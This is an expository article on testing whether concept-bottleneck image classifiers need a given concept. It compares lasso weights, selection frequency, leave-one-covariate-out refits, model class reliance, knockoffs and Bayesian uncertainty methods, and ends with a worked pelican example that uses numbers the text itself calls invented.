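A reader could take the sentence "it is a zebra because of its stripes" in three ways. The weakest is that the fitted model gives "striped" a nonzero weight and counts it toward the class. A stronger claim is that the scores for "striped" help to predict the class even when all the other concept scores are available. Calling "striped" decisive makes the strongest claim, that no equally accurate model can do without it.

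### What a weight does establish

A defender of concept models could accept that selection is unstable and still read the weights, because the final layer is a weighted sum and its weights describe it exactly. If "striped" has a weight of 0.9, raising its score by one standard deviation raises the total for "zebra" by 0.9, even if every other training run would have dropped the concept. If a hospital's model flags a patient's X-ray, the patient wants to know which concepts contributed to that decision, and the models the hospital might have trained instead had no part in it. The weights are also the right place to look for faults in a deployed model, such as a positive weight on "jungle" for "deer", which matter whether or not another model would have them.

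All of this is correct, but it supports only the claim that a model uses a concept. In the two-concept example, one model has a weight of 0.40 on concept 1 and another has a weight of 0.37 on concept 2. Each explanation is true of its own model, and the two conflict only when someone reads them as statements about the class.

We learn little about how much a model depends on a concept from knowing that the model uses it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that inclusion by the lasso does not describe how much a model relies on a variable.

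### Why a high selection frequency is not enough

A concept that the lasso selects in 98 of 100 refits is a stable choice, but it may add no information. In Zhao and Yu's example, where the irrepresentable condition fails, the lasso selects the summary "a water bird" in practically every large sample, although the two features it summarizes can fit the data just as well without it.

A frequently selected concept can also have a tiny weight. Suppose a concept has a correlation of 0.12 with the label and none with the other concepts, and the dataset has 20,000 images. At λ₁ = 0.1 and σ² = 1, about 98% of half-samples select it, but its weight is 0.02 and it adds less than half a percentage point to the variance explained. With enough images, selection frequency shows whether a concept is strong enough to overcome the penalty, but not by how much.

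### Refitting without the concept

The direct test is to delete the concept from the list, refit the final layer, and compare the two models on images neither has seen. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, also covers leave-one-group-out, the version for whole groups. The usual score, as *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it, is the reduced model's average loss on the test images minus the full model's.

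The builder should delete the concept for all classes. Otherwise a negative weight on "striped" for "horse" could compensate for the missing positive weight for "zebra". The builder should also tune λ again so that both models use the same number of concepts. The reduced model may well select different concepts, as *High Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2023) notes for this kind of test. This is desirable here because it allows proxies to replace the deleted concept.

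*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for the best possible models under cross-entropy, the score is nonzero exactly when the concept carries information about the class that the other concepts lack. A linear final layer is seldom the best possible model, so it can lose accuracy without a concept even when that concept only stands in for a nonlinear combination of the others.

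The table shows the share of the label's variance that an unpenalized linear model explains after each deletion. The first pair is the running example, with ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50 and c₂ = 0.47. In the second pair, both concepts correlate at 0.50 with the label.

| Deleted | Running example | Two equal proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Concept 1 | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| Concept 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
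| Both | 0% | 0% |

For the equal proxies, either deletion costs almost nothing, although the two concepts together account for everything the model can predict. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) describes this weakness, and *Feature Importance* (2023) names it correlation distortion. For a linear model without a penalty, the loss from deleting concept j is

$$w_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)$$

where R_j² is the share of the concept's own variance that the other concepts explain. At ρ = 0.95, the factor 1 − R_j² is about 0.10, so the test credits a concept with a tenth of what its weight would suggest. At ρ = 0.9999, the factor is 0.0002.

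The ImageNet version of Label-Free CBM has more concepts than underlying features, so the remaining concept scores can normally reproduce any deleted score. With a dense final layer, no single concept would then add any information. The test is useful for such a model only if the number of concepts per class is limited. With a limit of 30, it can support only the claim that every equally accurate model within that limit needs the concept.

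### Is the loss real, and is it large?

Each test image gives one difference in loss between the two models, and the average of these differences has a standard error. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) uses a normal approximation for such an average to test whether the true difference is zero. But if the concept adds nothing, the two ideal models are identical and every difference is zero, so the differences have no variance and the normal approximation doesn't apply.

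Testing whether the loss in accuracy differs from zero also doesn't show that a concept is needed, because with enough images the test would flag even the concept with a weight of 0.02. It is better to fix in advance the largest loss that still counts as "equally accurate" and test whether the measured loss clearly exceeds it.

Small classes make this difficult. If a species has 30 test photographs, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the model's accuracy on that species. Cross-entropy loss is more sensitive to small changes because it uses the predicted probabilities, but 30 photographs are still a small sample.

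The test is also slow. At GLM-SAGA's speed on 50,000 photographs, refitting without each of 30 concepts in turn would take more than 16 hours. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) avoids refitting by hiding random subsets of the concepts during training and telling the classifier which ones are missing, so that it can predict from any subset. On CUB, the classifier reached its best accuracy with 6 of 28 concepts, chosen separately for each photograph, which suggests that few of the 28 are indispensable for any one bird. But the classifier is a small neural network, and a model fitted to one particular subset might do better on it, so this method could overstate how much a concept matters.

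Another option is to compare the whole regularization path with and without the concept, as in *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020). The two paths can differ greatly even when the concept is easy to replace. In the running example, deleting concept 1 raises concept 2's weight from zero to 0.37 at λ₁ = 0.1, but the predictions barely change. The path test therefore shows how the weights depend on one another, but it is a poor guide to whether the classifier needs the concept.

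### Refitting without the whole cluster

Deleting one concept at a time misses the value of a group, a limitation that *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) also notes. Repeating the test with the whole concept cluster deleted fixes this. If performance doesn't drop when either "striped" or "black-and-white pattern" is removed alone, but drops a lot when both are removed, the model needs one of the two.

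A large loss from deleting a cluster may reflect only the cluster's size, so it helps to compare it with the loss from deleting random groups of the same size. A small loss is also ambiguous, because the concept layer may have learned to infer one property from another, as in the masking tests on bird photographs. If the score for "a savanna" partly depends on stripes, a model without the two pattern concepts still gets some information about the pattern.

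One accurate refit without a concept is enough to show that accurate classification doesn't require it. A failed refit is weaker evidence that the concept is needed, because another fitting procedure might find an accurate model that the lasso missed. Fisher and colleagues call the refit score "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models produced by the same fitting procedure.

### Model class reliance

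Fisher and colleagues propose to examine all good models instead of two. They first measure how much one model relies on a concept, by exchanging that concept's scores between randomly paired images and leaving everything else in place:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\text{expected loss with the concept's scores exchanged}}{\text{ordinary expected loss}}$$

A reliance value of 1 means that a model does not rely on the concept, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles when the concept's values are shuffled across examples. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models in a chosen class whose loss is within a tolerance of a reference model's. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class depends on the concept, which supports the claim that the concept is needed. If the highest value is near 1, no good model in the class relies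 on it much.

For the running example, take all linear models whose absolute weights sum to at most 0.6, and count a model as good if its squared error is within 5% of the lowest possible. The ranges, cut off below at 1, are:

| Scores exchanged | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Concept 2 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Both together | 1.39 | 1.79 |

A good model can leave out concept 1 or concept 2, but not both. This depends on the tolerance, which is how far a good model's error can be above the minimum. The best model without concept 1 has an error 3.9% above the minimum, so concept 1 would be necessary at a tolerance of 3%.

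The highest reliance on concept 1 also depends on the class of models, and would exceed 4 without the limit on the weights. A model with weights of 1.16 and −0.66 is still within the 5% tolerance, and its large opposite weights nearly cancel on real images. Exchanging one score creates combinations that never occur, such as a high score for "grey wings" with a very low one for "grey tail", so the weights no longer cancel.

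To avoid this, Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version that exchanges scores only between images that match on all the other concepts. In the running example, the lasso's model has a reliance of 1.53 on concept 1. If the scores for concepts 1 and 2 are linearly related, its conditional reliance is only 1.06, because concept 2 carries most of the same information. Exact matches are rare with continuous scores, so Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting each score from the others and exchanging only the prediction errors.

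They applied the ordinary version to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Florida, they modelled the COMPAS scores, with a tolerance of about 10%. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00, which means no reliance, to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model therefore relied on the second group, while at least one did not need the first. Extending these results to COMPAS itself requires assuming that one of the good models relies on each group as much as COMPAS does.

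The refit score for race and sex, a ratio of losses, was 0.94, so the model without them did slightly better on the test data. From this score alone, a builder would not learn that other good models could rely on race and sex so heavily that scrambling those values would raise their loss by 56%.

The range is practical to compute for linear regression, with or without a ridge-type limit on the weights. For other convex losses, such as the final layer's cross-entropy, Fisher and colleagues can bound the range, but the upper end may be slow to compute, and the bound may be very loose when there are many concepts. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) gets the exact range for small trees by listing every good one, but a final layer has continuous weights, so its good models can't all be listed.

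A range also doesn't show how concepts substitute for each other. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all features at once, which would show that a model that relies little on concept 1 has to rely on concept 2. The range can also change with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures computed over the set of good models are not stable. Fisher and colleagues therefore add bootstrap intervals, which widened the race and sex range to 1.00–1.73.

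### Knockoffs and the problem of tiny effects

Three methods for concept explanations address parts of this problem. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) presents the one closest to a formal test. This method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected concepts that are unimportant.

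A knockoff is an artificial version of a concept's scores, generated without using the labels, that has the same correlations with the other concepts as the original. Xu and colleagues fit one L1-penalized model to all the originals and knockoffs together. For each concept, they subtract the absolute weight of the knockoff from that of the original. For an unimportant concept, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. They use this estimate to set the cut-off for selecting concepts. They train the concept layer on one part of the data and select concepts on another.

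One test of knockoffs used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. The class labels were generated from a known, sparse set of concepts so that false selections could be counted. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate, averaged over ten trials, below the 10% target. Ordinary L1 selection usually did not, and it produced many false selections when the penalty λ was small.

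With real class labels, the result was much less useful. When concepts were learned in standard ways, the knockoff method selected over 80% of them, both for recognizing digits in coloured images and for predicting gender on CelebA. For the digits, it kept colour and brightness along with shape and width. Xu and colleagues explain that the method treats a concept as unimportant only if its coefficient is exactly zero, and almost every learned concept has some relation to the label. The method was therefore testing for even a little added information, which nearly every concept provides.

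One proposed solution is to put an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights while the concept layer is still learning. This reduced the number of selected concepts, and colour and brightness were among those dropped. It may give a better model, but it changes the concepts, so it doesn't show which of the original ones are decisive for a class. Training the classifier and concept layer together also risks leaking class information into the concept scores.

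At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the cut-off rule selects either at least ten concepts or none. If a class has only five real reasons, the target would have to be at least 20% for the rule to select just those five. Correlation also weakens the comparison between concepts and their knockoffs. For two concepts with ρ = 0.95 treated alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its original, which makes the original hard to distinguish from its knockoff.

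### Putting uncertainty on the weights

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) presents U-ACE, which explains an existing image classifier instead of training a bottleneck. U-ACE gives each concept weight a mean and a variance. CLIP supplies the concept scores, and U-ACE treats a score as noisy if the classifier's own features cannot reproduce it well. It then fits a linear regression from the scores to the classifier's output, with a Bayesian prior that pulls the weights of noisier concepts more strongly toward zero, like a ridge penalty with a different strength for each concept. It ranks concepts by each weight's mean divided by its standard deviation.

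Piratla and colleagues compared the top 20 concepts for each of 50 kinds of scene with a reference ranking from a lasso fitted to human annotations of the same images. On a rank scale of 0 to 1, U-ACE differed from the reference by an average of 0.09 on one dataset and 0.11 on another, while weights computed as in Label-Free CBM differed by 0.19 and 0.20. When they explained the same classifier with each dataset in turn, U-ACE's ranks changed by 0.19 on average and the Label-Free CBM ranks by 0.32. In a separate test on ImageNet, U-ACE placed a known misleading feature among its top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, compared with 31 for Label-Free CBM.

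The reference ranking moved by 0.41 between the two datasets, more than twice as much as U-ACE, so agreement with it is a doubtful measure of quality. U-ACE is also stable partly because it gives near-zero importance to concepts that are rare in a dataset. That is sensible, but it does not show which of two common proxies matters.

When concepts are correlated, the variances of their individual weights can mislead. In the refit table, with 100 images and no prior, the two equal proxies each have an estimated weight of about 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so neither looks important. Their sum, however, is 0.51 with a standard deviation of only 0.09. Ranking by mean over standard deviation would push both concepts down, much as vote splitting does in stability selection. The individual variances leave out the covariance between the weights, so a report should also give the uncertainty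 of the cluster's total.

### Sampling many sets of concepts

BC-LLM, introduced in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), produces a collection of concept sets instead of selecting a single one. The method starts with a small set of concepts, usually four to ten. It repeatedly drops one, shows a language model a summary of part of the data, and asks it for replacements. It accepts a replacement with a probability that depends on how well the old and new sets predict the rest of the data. Each step yields a concept set, and a concept's degree of support is the share of these sets that contain it.

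Feng and colleagues tested the method on 37 tasks, each of which involved distinguishing the species in one bird family. Its average accuracy was 0.680 (95% interval 0.614–0.747), compared with 0.640 (0.573–0.707) for a model whose concepts a language model proposed only once. The intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of better accuracy.

The more relevant result comes from hospital notes with simulated outcomes, where one true concept was whether the note mentions smoking. BC-LLM kept several wordings of this concept instead of settling on one. Feng and colleagues consider this desirable because the data could hardly distinguish between the wordings.

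Another classifier predicted readmission from the notes of 1,000 heart failure patients. "History of drug use" had a share of 0.76 and "substance dependence" had 0.06. Their share as a cluster must lie between 0.76 and 0.82, depending on how often the two appear together.

These shares are rough estimates. The experiments use only five passes through the concept set, and Feng and colleagues say that more passes, such as ten, help for measuring uncertainty. All the shares reported for the readmission model are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that they come from about 17 sets. Successive sets differ by at most one concept, so they are far from independent. A concept that appeared in all 17 sets would be a good candidate for being necessary, but refitting the model without it would still be a better test.

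### A procedure, and what it allows a builder to say

A builder can combine these checks in the following order:

1. Set aside test images. Form the concept clusters from scores on separate images, and fix the threshold π, the tolerated loss of accuracy and the number of concepts per class.
2. Refit the classifier on random half-samples and save every selected set with the signs of its weights. Retrain the concept layer for at least some of the refits.
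3. Count the selection frequency of each concept and of each cluster.
4. For everything that passes, refit on all the training images without the concept, then without its whole cluster, and measure the loss on the test images.

The wording "this concept" is justified if the concept passes by itself and removing it alone reduces performance by clearly more than the tolerance. "One of these concepts" is justified if no member of the cluster qualifies alone, but the cluster passes and removing all of it reduces performance by more than the tolerance. In every other case, the right wording is "no stable reason found".

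This example applies the procedure to the class "pelican", using invented numbers. The threshold is π = 0.9 and the tolerance is 1 percentage point of accuracy. The test set has 5,000 photographs of pelicans and 5,000 of other birds. If a refit changes whether the classifier is right on 4% of these 10,000 photographs, the standard error of the loss in accuracy is 0.2 percentage points.

| Concept or cluster | Selected in how many of 100 refits | Accuracy lost without it (points) | Wording |
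|---|---|---|---|
| A throat pouch | 99 | 6.0 | This concept |
| The ocean | 52 | 0.1 | – |
| The sea | 47 | 0.2 | – |
| The ocean or the sea | 97 | 2.4 | One of these concepts |
| A water bird | 98 | 0.1 | No stable reason found |
| A pier | 35 | 0.3 | No stable reason found |

"A throat pouch" passes both tests. "The ocean" and "the sea" each fail alone, but the model needs one of them. They mean the same thing, so the explanation can use either phrase. It should also mention that the phrase describes the background, not the bird, because the tests measure what helps on these photographs, and a pelican in a zoo has no sea behind it.

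"A water bird" has almost the highest selection frequency in the table, yet the other concepts compensate when it is removed. The builder can still report that the fitted model uses it and give its weight. "A pier" fails the frequency check, so the builder did not need to refit the model without it.

The published explanation would then read, "With this list of concepts, recognizing pelicans to within 1 point of the full model's accuracy requires 'throat pouch' and either 'sea' or 'ocean'." It should state the 1-point tolerance because at 3 points only 'throat pouch' would be required.
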